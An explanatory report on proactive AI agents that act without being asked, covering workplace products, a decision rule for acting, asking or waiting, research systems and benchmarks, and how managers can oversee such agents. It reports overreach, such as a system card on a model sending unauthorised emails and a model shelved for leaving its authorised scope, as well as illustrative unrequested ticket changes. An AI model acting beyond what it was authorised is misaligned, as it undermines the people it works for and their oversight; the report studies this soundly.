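# AI agents that act without being asked, and how far managers can oversee them

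## What it means for an AI agent to act unasked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of steps. A chatbot answers questions with text, but an agent can also search stored files, change a calendar entry or file a bug report, then use the result to choose its next step. Slack's *Proactive AI Agents*, an explainer from the workplace chat company, describes this as a continuous loop of sensing, reasoning, planning and acting.

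A reactive agent starts that loop only when a person asks. A proactive agent can start work nobody asked for, because it infers from messages, files and past behaviour that somebody wants it done. The inferred intent is what the agent concludes a person wants, as opposed to what the person said. An agent's manager is the person who answers for its work, whatever their job title.

In a hypothetical product team of ten, a product manager, six engineers, two designers and a tester share an AI agent. It can read and post in the team's chat, see and change everyone's calendar, edit the shared documents, and open, edit and close entries ("tickets") in the bug tracker. The product manager is accountable for what the agent does. The team plans to release a new version of its app on Friday.

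### Who picks the goal

The agent might come to change the team's calendar in any of three ways.

- **It follows an instruction.** The manager types "move Thursday's release meeting to 3 p.m." and the agent moves it.
- **It chooses the means to a delegated goal.** The manager types "find a time before Friday when all ten of us can meet". The agent might compare calendars, message the two people with conflicts, or shift somebody's one-to-one to make room.
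- **It chooses the goal.** Nobody types anything to the agent. On Wednesday an engineer writes in the chat that the login fix isn't holding, and the tester replies that she can't sign off this week. The agent infers that the team wants to postpone, moves the release meeting to Monday and posts a note about the change.

The word "autonomy" can refer to choosing how to pursue an assigned goal or to choosing the goal itself, and the two are easily confused. How long an agent works unattended is a poor guide to whether anyone wanted the work, because an agent can work alone for hours on a goal that a person gave it, and one that takes ten seconds to move a meeting may have picked that goal itself.

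An unrequested act is anything an agent does that no instruction called for. It can be a whole new task, such as postponing the release meeting, or an addition to a task that somebody requested. Suppose the tester asks for a list of open login bugs. The agent lists eleven, but without being asked it also merges two tickets that it classes as duplicates and lowers the priority of another.

These two forms of initiative present different problems. The additions are easier to judge because the tester can compare what happened with what she asked for, but they are also easier to miss because she has what she wanted and little reason to look further. The postponed meeting is much harder to judge, but it is hard to miss because ten people get a calendar notice.

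It can be hard to tell an addition from a means. If the tester wanted a list without repeats, merging the duplicates was arguably a step towards it. A reasonable test is whether the requested result needed the change. Here it didn't, because the agent could have marked the likely duplicates in the list and left the tracker alone. The test won't settle every case, because people leave some of their expectations unstated and would be frustrated by a colleague who did only what their words required.

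An unrequested act isn't automatically a fault. It is overreach if it goes beyond what the responsible people authorised or would accept. Overreach also differs from error. An agent that moves a meeting to Monday may have chosen the right day and still have overreached, if setting the date was the product manager's job.

### The missing request

Economists have long studied what happens when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent (in an older sense of the word), and cannot fully observe them. Patients and shareholders are principals, for example, and their surgeons and chief executives are agents. Kenneth Arrow, writing in the 1980s, distinguished two sources of difficulty. With hidden information, the agent knows something about the situation that the principal doesn't. With hidden action, the principal sees the result but not what the agent did. The result depends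 on both the agent's action and the circumstances, so a principal who sees only the result can't tell whether a bad one came from a bad action or bad luck.

The product team's agent has both features. It can read every channel, calendar and ticket, but the manager reads only a fraction of them. It may take dozens of steps on a task while the manager sees only one chat message.

The analogy has limits. One textbook remedy for hidden action is to pay by results, but this has no obvious counterpart for software, which draws no wage and gains nothing by shirking. Its acts depart from what the manager wants mainly because it misinterprets people or because its training rewarded something slightly different. Monitoring applies better. Unlike a surgeon, software can record each step it takes, so a lack of time to read the record is often a bigger problem than being unable to see the action. The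 review load is the time people must spend each day checking an agent's acts.

With a reactive agent, the manager has the request, *r*, which partly makes up for all this. Somebody who asked for a list of open login bugs can compare *x* with *r* and spot a missing bug without knowing much about *a* or *s*. When the agent postpones the release meeting unasked, there is no *r*. The manager has to work out whether anybody wanted the change, whether the agent was entitled to make it, and whether the agent made it properly. Only the last of these resembles ordinary checking. To answer the first question, the manager must go back to the chat the agent drew on, which is the information the manager lacked, and form a separate view of it.

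Whether an action is wanted also depends on which of the team's ten members is judging. The engineers may be relieved to have the weekend, while the product manager has promised a customer delivery on Friday.

Managers already oversee employees who take initiative, without a written request to compare it against. They judge that initiative by what the role covers, what the person has handled well before, and what people in that office would normally ask about first. A team can write a similar mandate for a proactive agent, which gives its manager a standard, though a much looser one than a request. A mandate can put the release date off limits, but it can't settle whether a particular bug was worth an afternoon of two engineers' time.

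Inaction also becomes harder to judge. When a reactive agent fails to do something, the person who asked for it complains. If a proactive agent posts nothing about the failing login fix, quite possibly nobody notices, because nobody asked for a post.

### From the paperclip to the team channel

Software that guesses what people want is older than language models. Microsoft's Office 97 included the Office Assistant, an animated character that popped up to offer help. The default character was a paperclip that users came to call Clippy. Typing "Dear" at the top of a page could prompt it to offer help writing a letter. Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research had built a prototype, Lumiere, that estimated from a user's actions the probability that the user needed help with a particular task. The Office Assistant used much simpler rules for when to interrupt and kept no lasting profile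 of the user. People came to loathe it because it interrupted their work in response to a single cue, repeated offers they had already turned down, and kept treating experienced users as beginners. Microsoft switched it off by default in Office XP in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007.

Yet a wrong guess by Clippy could waste only a few seconds, because it offered help and then waited for the user to click. Later assistants such as Siri, Alexa and the first ChatGPT mostly waited for the user to speak or type. They could misunderstand a request, but they rarely acted on one the user hadn't made.

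In 2026 several companies advertise workplace and personal agents that act without being asked. The claim is truer of some agents than of others. Slack, for example, at first advertised more than its built-in assistant, Slackbot, could do. When Slack relaunched Slackbot as an AI agent in January 2026, it promised that the assistant "anticipates your needs", but then explained that the user starts a conversation with it. In April Slack wrote that Slackbot "doesn't even wait to be asked", describing a feature that lets users schedule recurring tasks. On 28 October Slack made a more substantial change by adding tasks triggered by events, such as a new message or an emoji reaction. For instance, when someone posts an invoice question in a channel, Slackbot can check it against company policy, draft a reply and alert the approver, who reviews the draft and sends it.

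Even then, the user chooses the event and the action in advance. Under Slack's definition, people set the rules for when a proactive agent acts. Under the stricter definition used here, an event-triggered task is a request made ahead of time, so Slackbot remains largely reactive.

Google's Gemini Spark works in much the same way. It launched in May 2026 for paying subscribers and works across a user's email, calendar and files. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* explained in July that the user sets the trigger, either a time or a condition such as an email arriving. Spark was then open only to personal accounts, so it was never quite a colleague in the product team's sense (Google's Team Agent is a separate product). Google is now dropping the Spark name. Kerns (2026), in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*, reported in October that a "Task" button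 had replaced the Spark label in the mobile app. UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode*, relaying The Verge, reported the full renaming to Tasks in Gemini and free access in six countries. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* promises "proactive action on your behalf, under your direction", and the last three words matter most because the user still writes the task.

Claude Tag, from the AI company Anthropic, picks tasks for itself. It puts the Claude model into a team's Slack channels, where everybody in a channel shares the same Claude. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (23 June 2026) described an optional "ambient" mode in which Claude flags information people might need and follows up on threads that have gone quiet. Anthropic's *Best practices for using @Claude*, from the same month, told users that by default Claude responds only when somebody tags it. By July, Anthropic's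 *Control when Claude Tag responds* presented unprompted replies as ordinary behaviour, which members could reduce if they found it noisy. A manager who had read only the June guidance could easily have thought that Claude still replied only when tagged.

The larger change came on 13 August. Until then a small classifier had looked at each new message by itself and made a yes-or-no decision about whether Claude should act. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) illustrates the weakness with two engineers who are chasing the same bug. One has a theory and the other has the evidence for it, but neither message asks for anything, so the classifier passed over both. Anthropic removed the classifier. Claude now draws on the whole channel, its memory and any standing instructions, and makes one of four moves:

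- it replies briefly;
- it starts longer work in a thread;
- it passes the message to work already under way;
- it stays silent.

In Anthropic's illustration, Claude opens a thread with an investigation already under way and adds both engineers. Nobody requested this new task, but Claude still works within the tools and permissions the organisation has set.

Anthropic reports a "roughly 30%" improvement in Claude's decisions about when to respond, but the announcement gives no error rate before or after, so a manager can't work out how often Claude still misjudges a channel. Both this change and the provisions for silence are aimed at Clippy's fault of guessing from one cue. Claude stops following a channel where it repeatedly finds nothing to add, and any member can switch off automatic responses. But a wrong guess can now do more harm than a Clippy pop-up did, because it can start an unnecessary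 investigation and take two engineers away from their work to read about it.

Standing instructions make it harder to separate reactive agents from proactive ones. Anthropic's *Tag Claude in Slack* suggests asking Claude Tag to watch a channel and flag anything urgent. The user sets that goal, but the agent decides what counts as urgent. It would have almost nothing to infer if it were told to act whenever somebody adds a certain emoji. A team could therefore end up with something close to a proactive agent by giving a reactive one a vague enough instruction.

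### Where a person can step in

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently, can weaken a person's checks on an agent before, during or after it acts. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described the bias in the 1990s, in research on aircraft cockpits and similar settings. They distinguished errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, from errors of commission, where people follow the machine although other evidence contradicts it. Unrequested acts plausibly make the bias worse, because a manager who didn't ask for something may have no prior expectation to compare it with. If an agent postpones a meeting unasked, for example, its own note may be the first the manager hears of any reason to postpone.

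Before the agent acts, the manager can use an approval prompt, which lets a person allow or refuse a single action. Slack says Slackbot requires a click on "Confirm" before it adds content to a shared document, and UA.News reports that Google's agent pauses for permission before a purchase. In a plan review, a person checks everything the agent intends to do before it starts. Both checks take more work when nobody requested the action. Someone who has just asked about Monday can quickly answer "Move the release meeting to Monday?", but anyone else has to read the chat first.

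A person can watch and interrupt an agent while it works, but only if somebody knows the work has begun. Slackbot, for example, displays its steps as it goes and has a stop button. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, on a forerunner of Spark, warned users that they may be unable to stop an unintended task if a scheduled action runs while they are offline. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* likewise advised against scheduling sensitive tasks. Those users had at least set the schedule themselves, whereas a proactive agent may run unwatched because nobody knew it had started. An automated monitor can fill part of that gap. This is software, often another AI model, that checks an agent's actions and blocks or reports some of them.

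After-the-fact review checks what the agent has already done, using records or results. Claude Tag keeps fairly full records for this purpose. Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?* describes an audit view of scheduled and one-time tasks across the organisation, and code changes that link back to the Slack thread where they began. Anthropic promises that the question of what Claude did, and who asked for it, "always has an answer". But nobody asked for the bug investigation in Anthropic's illustration. The link takes the manager to a conversation between two engineers, and the manager still has to read it and decide whether they wanted help.

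## When an agent should act, ask or wait

An agent that hasn't been given a request has to estimate how likely it is that people want it to act. If an engineer writes that the login fix isn't holding, the team is more likely to want to postpone the release, but the agent can't be sure. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) set out a rule for deciding whether to act, ask or wait in such cases, and researchers in 2026 still build agents on versions of it.

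### The threshold for acting

Horvitz starts from four possible outcomes: the agent acts or doesn't, and the user either wanted the act or didn't. Let *p* be the probability that somebody wants the act. Let *b* be the benefit of a wanted act, compared with leaving it undone, and *c* the cost of an unwanted one, compared with doing nothing. On average, acting gains *pb* and loses (1 − *p*)*c*. The gain is larger, and the agent should act, when

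*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Horvitz scores outcomes from zero to one, but minutes of people's time work just as well. Suppose the product team's agent could draft an agenda for the release meeting. This saves ten minutes if the manager wants an agenda, and otherwise takes two minutes to read and delete. The threshold is 2/12, or 0.17, so the agent should draft the agenda if there is more than a 17% chance that the manager wants it. Emailing the client to say that the release is delayed would also save ten minutes, but a wrong message might take four hours of calls and apologies to repair, which raises the threshold to 240/250, or 0.96.

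An agent that is 90% sure should therefore draft the agenda but not send the email. If it used the same confidence threshold for every task, it would be either too hesitant to draft documents or too quick to contact clients.

The harms and benefits of acting also change during the day. Horvitz points out that an unwanted act does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more if the agent doesn't act, which lowers the threshold. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) applies much the same rule to programming assistants that can notify, ask, draft or stay silent, with a penalty for interruption that varies by developer and phase of the work.

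Lowering *c* is often easier than raising *p*. Horvitz tried out his ideas in LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft Outlook that estimated from an email's text whether its reader wanted to schedule something. When LookOut couldn't identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz calls this "doing less" under uncertainty. The product team's agent could write the client email and leave it unsent. If the manager can delete an unwanted draft in two minutes, the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.17. The benefit also shrinks a little, because somebody still has to read the draft and send it.

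### What a question costs

The agent can also ask. Suppose a question costs *q* and the answer is always right. The agent then acts only when somebody wants it to, so asking is worth *pb* − *q* on average, while waiting is worth nothing. Asking beats acting when *q* is below (1 − *p*)*c*, the loss that the question prevents. It beats waiting when *q* is below *pb*, the benefit that the agent would otherwise forgo. With a one-minute question, the two acts look like this:

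| | Agenda (*b* = 10, *c* = 2) | Client email (*b* = 10, *c* = 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Act above this *p*, if the agent can't ask | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Ask above this *p* | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Act without asking above this *p* | 0.50 | 0.996 |

An agent that can ask should act alone less often. It should now be at least 50% sure before it writes the agenda unprompted, and in practice it should always ask about the email.

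In a team, the person who bears *q* often isn't the one who benefits. An agenda helps all ten people in the meeting, but the agent asks the manager, because the manager can authorise the work. The size of *q* also varies. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts the effort of understanding a request and deciding how to respond as part of the burden of asking. For an unrequested act, that effort includes catching up on the chat that led to it.

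Suppose the day's first question takes one minute of the manager's time and each further question takes six seconds more, because every interruption puts the manager further behind. Asking is no longer the best choice at any value of *p* once *q* exceeds *bc*/(*b* + *c*), which is 1.67 minutes for an agenda and 9.6 minutes for the client email. The eighth question takes 1.7 minutes, so by then a question about an agenda is not worthwhile, but one about the client email still can be. An agent that assumed a constant one minute would keep asking about agendas. *Ask Less, Ask Better* studies one remedy, an interruption budget, which caps the number of questions in a session and so gives the agent a reason to save them for acts with a large *c*. The daily total also limits how many agents one manager can supervise.

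The assumption that managers always answer correctly is optimistic. If a busy manager approves half of the unwanted acts an agent asks about, asking prevents only half the loss it was meant to prevent, and the agent carries out the approved acts with apparent permission.

Waiting is often worth more than the zero assigned to it above. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a review of the field, says that waiting has option value because better evidence may arrive. On Wednesday the agent loses little by leaving the release meeting as scheduled, since the engineers might repair the login fix overnight, but by Friday morning it has nothing left to wait for. The review also notes that the answer to a question is valuable only if it could change what the agent does next. If the team will hold the release meeting whatever happens, the agent gains nothing by asking on Wednesday whether the fix will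 work.

### How current systems estimate what people want

LookOut estimated one probability about one kind of task, using a classifier its developers trained on about 1,000 emails. A current agent first has to work out which tasks to consider.

*PASK* (2026) describes a system that reads incoming text piece by piece and chooses each time between staying silent, giving quick help such as explaining a concept, and consulting its long-term memory for a fuller look at what the user might need. *ProACT* (2026), which deals with group conversations, adds that the agent should stay silent when the group is already making progress or sorting out its own problem, a condition that suits a team channel. For example, two engineers who are halfway to a fix may need no help, even if their messages look alarming.

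The agent then combines what it has just seen with what it remembers. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how ProAct (a different system, despite the name) does this in the idle time between a user's messages. In the paper's running example, a user asks ProAct to schedule a project review for 10 a.m. the next day. ProAct schedules the review and then goes through four steps.

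1. **It updates its memory.** ProAct keeps a profile of the user's interests, goals and traits, a running summary of past conversations, and individual facts. It even labels the user's messages with one of seven emotions. In the example, its memory also holds progress notes, a risk log and project milestones.
2. **It predicts needs.** From the conversation and the memory it lists things the user may soon want, each with a reason and a confidence. Slides for the review get 0.90, a summary of risks 0.82, an agenda 0.72 and updated definitions of some project metrics 0.70. ProAct drops any prediction below 0.6.
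3. **It decides what to prepare.** It scores each prediction from 0 to 100 on relevance, on how much is missing from its knowledge, on what the work would add, and on timeliness. The average has to reach 60. The slides score 90 and the risk summary 83, so ProAct gathers material for both. The agenda (54) and the definitions (55) fall short.
4. **It decides whether to interrupt.** ProAct estimates the value of delivering the result now, subtracts the estimated cost of the interruption and adds 50. Anything above 40 qualifies for a notification, but only the highest scorer goes out at once. The user gets the slide outline, and the risk summary waits for a later reply.

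The last step resembles Horvitz's rule but is more permissive. Because ProAct adds 50 and then requires only 40, it can interrupt even when it rates the drawbacks almost ten points above the value. Confidence also matters less than *p* does in Horvitz's rule. Once a prediction's confidence has passed 0.6, neither of the later formulas uses it, so a prediction just above 0.6 can outrank a nearly certain one. *PRISM* (2026) is closer to Horvitz's rule. It estimates separately whether the user needs help and whether the user would accept it, sets the threshold according to how harmful false alarms and misses would be, and uses slower reasoning only for cases near the threshold.

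Hu and colleagues tested ProAct on 200 invented scenarios with a simulated user. ProAct took 14.8% fewer turns to cover everything essential than a version that only answered questions, and the user had to ask 11.7% fewer questions. It met about 43% of the predictable needs before the user raised them. Prediction seems to account for most of the gain, because a version that searched in its idle time but made no predictions saved under 1% of turns.

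How often an agent proposes tasks is a poor measure of its usefulness. Another method in the same test, ProactiveAgent, proposed a task on 1,173 of 1,685 turns but anticipated only 32 of 1,572 predictable needs.

ProAct sometimes did harm. In a scenario about prioritising a museum's conservation work, the version that only answered questions covered all 14 of the user's needs, while ProAct covered seven. ProAct had anticipated some needs correctly, but the extra material seems to have crowded out the rest. None of the test's seven metrics counts unwelcome interruptions, so the results give more information about *b* than about *c*. The design still has an advantage for managers, because ProAct can prepare something without delivering it, and unwanted preparation uses computing without taking up anybody's attention.

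An agent may also remember what a user wants without knowing when to do it. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the agent to share some slides once they have been approved. When a later message mentions revisions to the slides, an agent that simply retrieves related memories may share them before they are approved. The paper's system, PRO-MEMORY, stores the goal, any condition attached to it, and links to the messages that support it. When new information arrives, the system checks whether the goal still stands and whether the condition has been met. It then acts, looks for a missing fact, or waits, and it retires a one-off goal after acting on it.

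PRO-MEMORY also does not let the same message serve as both the evidence for a stored goal and the cue to act on it. This is a sensible precaution against guessing from a single cue, which made Clippy so unpopular. The rest of the agent can still respond to an immediate need.

In one test, the agent had to remember to call an insurance desk at a set time, and the call was later cancelled. Two other memory systems proposed the call too early, and one proposed it again after the cancellation. PRO-MEMORY waited and then dropped the goal. Ordinary memory can even make an agent worse at taking initiative, so more memory does not guarantee a better *p*. With one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, standard retrieval raised the share of needs the agent missed from 52% to 73%, though it helped two larger models.

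An agent that correctly predicts what a user needs must also choose when to offer help. Horvitz found that people preferred to spend more time on longer emails before accepting help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. Timing is still an open problem 27 years later. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026), which Horvitz co-wrote, tested whether current models could tell from recordings when a person had finished one step of a physical task and was ready for the next instruction. Giving an instruction too early can cause mistakes, and giving it too late wastes time. No model was clearly best, and the paper concluded that much more progress was needed before trials with users would be informative.

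### Why half of an agent's initiative can be unwelcome

An agent can judge individual moments well and still be wrong about half the time it acts, because most moments require no action. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent considers 200 moments a day, such as new messages, ticket changes and calendar edits, and that ten of them contain a real need. It detects 90% of the needs and raises a false alarm at 5% of the other moments.

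- Of the ten needs, it acts on 9.
- Of the 190 other moments, it acts on 9.5.

The agent therefore takes 18.5 unrequested actions a day, and 51% of them are unwelcome, so an action that passes its filter has a *p* of only 0.49. Whether that is tolerable depends on the stakes. The team would gain 90 minutes in either case, but it would lose 19 minutes if all the actions were like the agenda and 38 hours if they were all like the client email.

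Detecting more of the real needs barely helps, since an agent that caught all ten would still be unwelcome 49% of the time. To reach the 0.96 that the client email requires, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%. Connecting the agent to more channels could increase the unwelcome share. If the number of moments doubled to 400 but the real needs rose only to 12, that share would grow to 64%.

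The 5% may well be generous. Bei and colleagues also tested PRO-MEMORY on recorded coding and writing sessions in which nobody asked for help, and an automated judge rejected between 38% and 42% of its proposals, depending on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the published rates imply that the agent made a proposal at 67 of the 122 moments when the judge saw no need for one. The rejected share for that model was as low as 39% only because the judge saw a need at almost half of all moments. Needs are presumably rarer in an ordinary working day, which would raise the rejected share. The exact figures deserve some caution because the judge was a model rather than the people being helped. *Proactive Service Agents* also notes that evidence across the field comes mostly from constructed examples, replayed data and short simulations.

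### Where the estimates go wrong

The simplest error is to infer the wrong goal. When the tester writes that she can't sign off this week, she may mean that she is on leave and a colleague should do it, but the agent takes her message as support for postponing. More context or a question would usually help.

An agent can have the right goal and still act at the wrong time, as with the slides and the insurance call. These mistakes are harder to spot afterwards because the record contains evidence that somebody wanted the act. The reviewer has to notice that the evidence was out of date or that its condition hadn't been met.

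The agent can also misjudge losses. If it puts the loss from a mistaken client email at 24 minutes instead of 240, its threshold drops from 0.96 to 0.71, and it will send the email when it is 80% sure, even if its estimate of *p* is perfect. In a team, the agent also has to decide whose losses to count. A manager is usually better placed than the agent to set these values. In 1999, LookOut let users enter their own utilities or directly set the thresholds for asking and acting.

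Finally, people have some needs that they haven't thought of yet. For example, the failing login fix may have exposed customers' accounts without anyone on the team considering it. The team would be very glad if somebody raised the possibility, but nothing in their messages or past behaviour suggests that they want this.

### The objection to treating initiative as optimisation

*Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) argues that this last kind of error exposes a flaw in the whole approach. Existing systems assume they have described the task correctly and choose among actions within it. Their uncertainty covers only what they already represent, so if something important is missing, even a well-calibrated probability is based on an incomplete picture.

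Suppose the agent weighs the bug reports, the calendars and the tester's message, and puts the probability that the team wants to postpone at 0.97. It may have been right in 97% of similar cases. But nothing it has read mentions the customer who is expecting delivery on Friday, so its estimate doesn't account for the customer. Moving the meeting to Monday can also hide the mistake, because the team may never have the Thursday conversation in which somebody would have mentioned the customer.

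Kaur and colleagues want an agent's commitment, meaning how consequential and irreversible its actions are, to depend on how well it understands the situation. An agent with a weak understanding may observe, suggest or make changes that people can easily reverse, but it shouldn't do anything final. They draw on organisational research that divides a job into a core of fixed duties, a surrounding zone where initiative is welcome because mistakes are correctable, and overreach beyond that. Employees learn these boundaries partly from how colleagues react. Kaur and colleagues argue that agents lack this feedback, and that training tends to reward them for finishing tasks rather than holding back.

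The expected-utility rule can account for much of this objection. An irreversible act has a large *c*, so the agent already needs more confidence before taking it. A designer can also add an allowance for what the agent has overlooked. At *p* = 0.97, sending the client email gains 2.5 minutes on average (9.7 gained less 7.2 lost). If there is also a 1% chance that some overlooked fact makes the email cost eight hours, the average result becomes a loss of about 2.3 minutes, and the agent should ask or wait. The same allowance hardly affects the agenda, because a document that people can delete is unlikely to cost anybody eight hours. The advice to keep acts reversible when understanding is weak therefore follows from the rule, provided the costs are estimated honestly.

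An earlier, anonymous version of *Knowing Isn't Understanding* argues that this way of managing initiative is necessary but presupposes that the system already understands the task well enough. That is true of the 1%, which the agent can't derive from its own model because it concerns what the model leaves out. People could estimate it from past surprises for acts that the agent repeats often, but they would have little evidence for a new kind of act. The paper offers no alternative measure, and lists how to represent the adequacy of an agent's understanding as an open question.

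The rule therefore still holds despite the objection, but managers have a good reason not to let the agent's own confidence decide whether it may do something irreversible. They can sort acts in advance by how hard they are to undo, and require the agent to ask before the hardest ones, whatever the value of *p*. For needs that nobody has formed, a question is often the agent's most useful contribution. Engineers can read "Could this bug expose customer accounts?" in a minute, and the agent can ask it without knowing the answer.

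## Judging an agent before it is deployed

Before an agent joins a team, its manager has no record of how it behaves there. The manager can still read the rules developers write for their models, see how models perform in the developers' tests and in independent ones, and try the agent on the team's work.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Each document describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the company trains them to follow it.

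OpenAI (2025) counts misreading a request among the main risks. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. OpenAI wants the model to notice which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, and to ask where that makes sense, but not about every detail. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI expects agents to fill in what a request leaves open while carefully controlling real-world effects.

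OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise two rules specifically for agents that the company added to its Model Spec in September 2025. The first is that an agent should behave like a consultant working under a scope of work, and act only where the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to the actions, the intermediate goals and the costs. The second is that it should prefer reversible steps, disrupt as little as possible, and disclose anything it can't undo. OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 update to the Spec mentions no change to either rule.

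A proactive agent acts without being asked, so it depends on implicit agreement, and the Spec limits where that agreement can come from. Instructions from OpenAI rank highest, followed by those from the product's developer and then the user. Text that the model reads through a tool has no authority by default. OpenAI added in October 2025 that such text can sometimes carry implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. So if the product team's agent reads the chat through a tool, the tester's message that she can't sign off is evidence about what the team wants, but it isn't an instruction to postpone. The agreement would have to come from somewhere else, such as the manager's standing permission for the agent to move meetings.

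Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more on judgement than on an agreed scope. Claude should consider what a person literally asks for, the goal behind it, and the person's unstated standards. It should also stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. Waiting for an answer during a long task can waste a lot of time, so Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, for example by making its choices visible and easy to reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

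When the tester asks for a list of open login bugs, Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidance both suggest that the agent should list the eleven bugs, add that two look like duplicates, and leave the tracker alone. In a similar example from Anthropic, someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. Under OpenAI's rules, the agent needs agreement to merge tickets or lower a priority, because the tester agreed only to a list and those changes would affect her colleagues' work. If the agent had good reason to think it had that agreement, it should still tell her what it changed.

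A harder case is a team that habitually merges duplicates on sight. The habit might count as implicit agreement under OpenAI's rules and as one of those unstated standards under Anthropic's. Under either, the model has to judge whether a habit among six engineers means that it may merge duplicates too, and no general document can settle that for a particular team.

OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec, the rules it intends them to follow, so a buyer needs to know how often a model breaks those rules.

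### What developers' own tests find

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model to report the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, described the model as sometimes too eager when operating a computer. The model took risky steps without asking first, and in rare cases it sent unauthorised emails to finish a task.

This is overreach, and it's useful for a manager to know that it happens with something as ordinary as email. But "rare" could mean very different rates. An agent that takes 18.5 unrequested actions a day, like the one in the earlier illustration, would overreach about once a week if one in 100 of those actions went too far, and about once every two years if one in 10,000 did. A team might accept only the second agent.

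Problems with scope can now hold up a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the decision followed internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is encouraging because it suggests that OpenAI treats scope as a condition for release. But a buyer has to choose among released models, and models that pass internal tests can still overstep their scope at quite different rates.

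### Spotting a need

Independent researchers have instead mostly tested whether agents anticipate what people need. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProactiveBench, one of the first such tests for language models. A model follows 233 recorded events from people's computer use, such as opening a browser tab or typing a search. After each event, it either proposes a task or stays silent.

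Lu and colleagues scored the proposals with a small model trained to predict human judgements. To build it, they had three people judge each proposal in a separate set. On 120 cases left out of its training, the model's judgements matched those of the human majority about 92% of the time.

The best model, a small one the researchers trained for the task, achieved an F1 score of 66.5%. F1 combines the share of needs that a model catches with the share of its proposals that users would accept. This model caught every need, but the judge rejected half of its proposals. Across the test, models failed mainly by offering unnecessary help. For example, GPT-4o-mini offered a quick-start guide when a user had only opened a code editor.

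The models date from 2024, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest. But the problem remained in 2026, when an automated judge rejected about four in ten of PRO-MEMORY's proposals.

The choice of score can change which model looks best. GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Sonnet on F1, by 64.6% to 31.7%, because Claude 3 Sonnet missed most of the cases where help was needed. But Lu and colleagues also counted how often each model did the right thing, including staying silent, and on that measure Claude 3 Sonnet was slightly ahead, by 52.4% to 49.8%. F1 is therefore a poor guide for a manager who mainly wants to avoid interruptions.

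A developer can also improve the figures without improving the agent's judgement. GPT-4o's share of rejected offers fell from 52% to 36% when it could suggest up to three tasks at once and an offer counted as accepted if the user would take any of them. Some users would welcome the choice, but the score doesn't count the time they spend reading three suggestions. Showing GPT-4o the judge's assessment of its draft proposals also cut the rejected share, to 45%, but the model then made so few offers that it caught only 57% of needs, down from 98%.

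In *Beyond Reactivity*, Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) used a three-step test, PROBE, to see whether agents can find a problem that nobody has pointed out and choose the right remedy. Each of its 1,000 cases contains about 80 emails, calendar entries and other documents belonging to an invented office worker. Some of these documents contain evidence of a problem, such as a missed deadline, and the evidence is often spread over several of them.

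1. **Search.** It picks out the relevant documents.
2. **Identify.** It states the problem. It gets full marks for getting every detail right, half marks for getting only the essential ones right, and otherwise nothing.
3. **Resolve.** It chooses one of about 25 actions and fills in details such as the recipient. Only one action is correct. If some documentation is missing, for instance, the right action may be to remind the colleague responsible, while the wrong ones include complaining to management and rewriting the document.

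GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 tied for the best score on the last step, at 40%. Newer models have replaced both, so where they failed is more informative. GPT-5 found 59% of the relevant documents and Claude Opus 4.1 found 41%, and both scored just over 40% for identifying the problem. Identifying the problem didn't guarantee a sensible remedy, since GPT-4.1-mini matched GPT-5 at identifying it but scored only half as much for its choice of action.

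People found the choice difficult too. Pasternak and colleagues gave three people a much shorter version, with the irrelevant documents removed and the rest summarised. One scored 88% on the choice of action and the other two scored 56%, an average of 67%. The gap may partly reflect how carefully each person worked, but it could also mean that the "right" action in an office is often a matter of opinion, in which case no agent would score close to 100%.

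### Learning what people leave unsaid

An agent can find a real problem and still handle it in a way its user dislikes, because the user never mentioned a preference. It could avoid this by asking about preferences in advance. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do.

The ATRBench test has 20 simulated users with 284 hidden preferences between them. For example, one user avoids crowded or loud events but never volunteers this. The agent first helps each user with a series of everyday tasks and may ask any questions. The user then goes offline, and the agent gets new tasks that each depend on one hidden preference, such as answering an invitation to a crowded event. A program checks the agent's first relevant decision, so the agent gets no credit for correcting a mistake later.

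Wu and colleagues tested eight models from the first half of 2026 or shortly before, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. On their own, the models got 15% to 24% of the later tasks right. When told the relevant preference, they got 83% to 97% right. Encouraging the models to ask, or making them ask a question in every session, closed at most about 16% of that gap. No model got more than 32% right without being told the preference.

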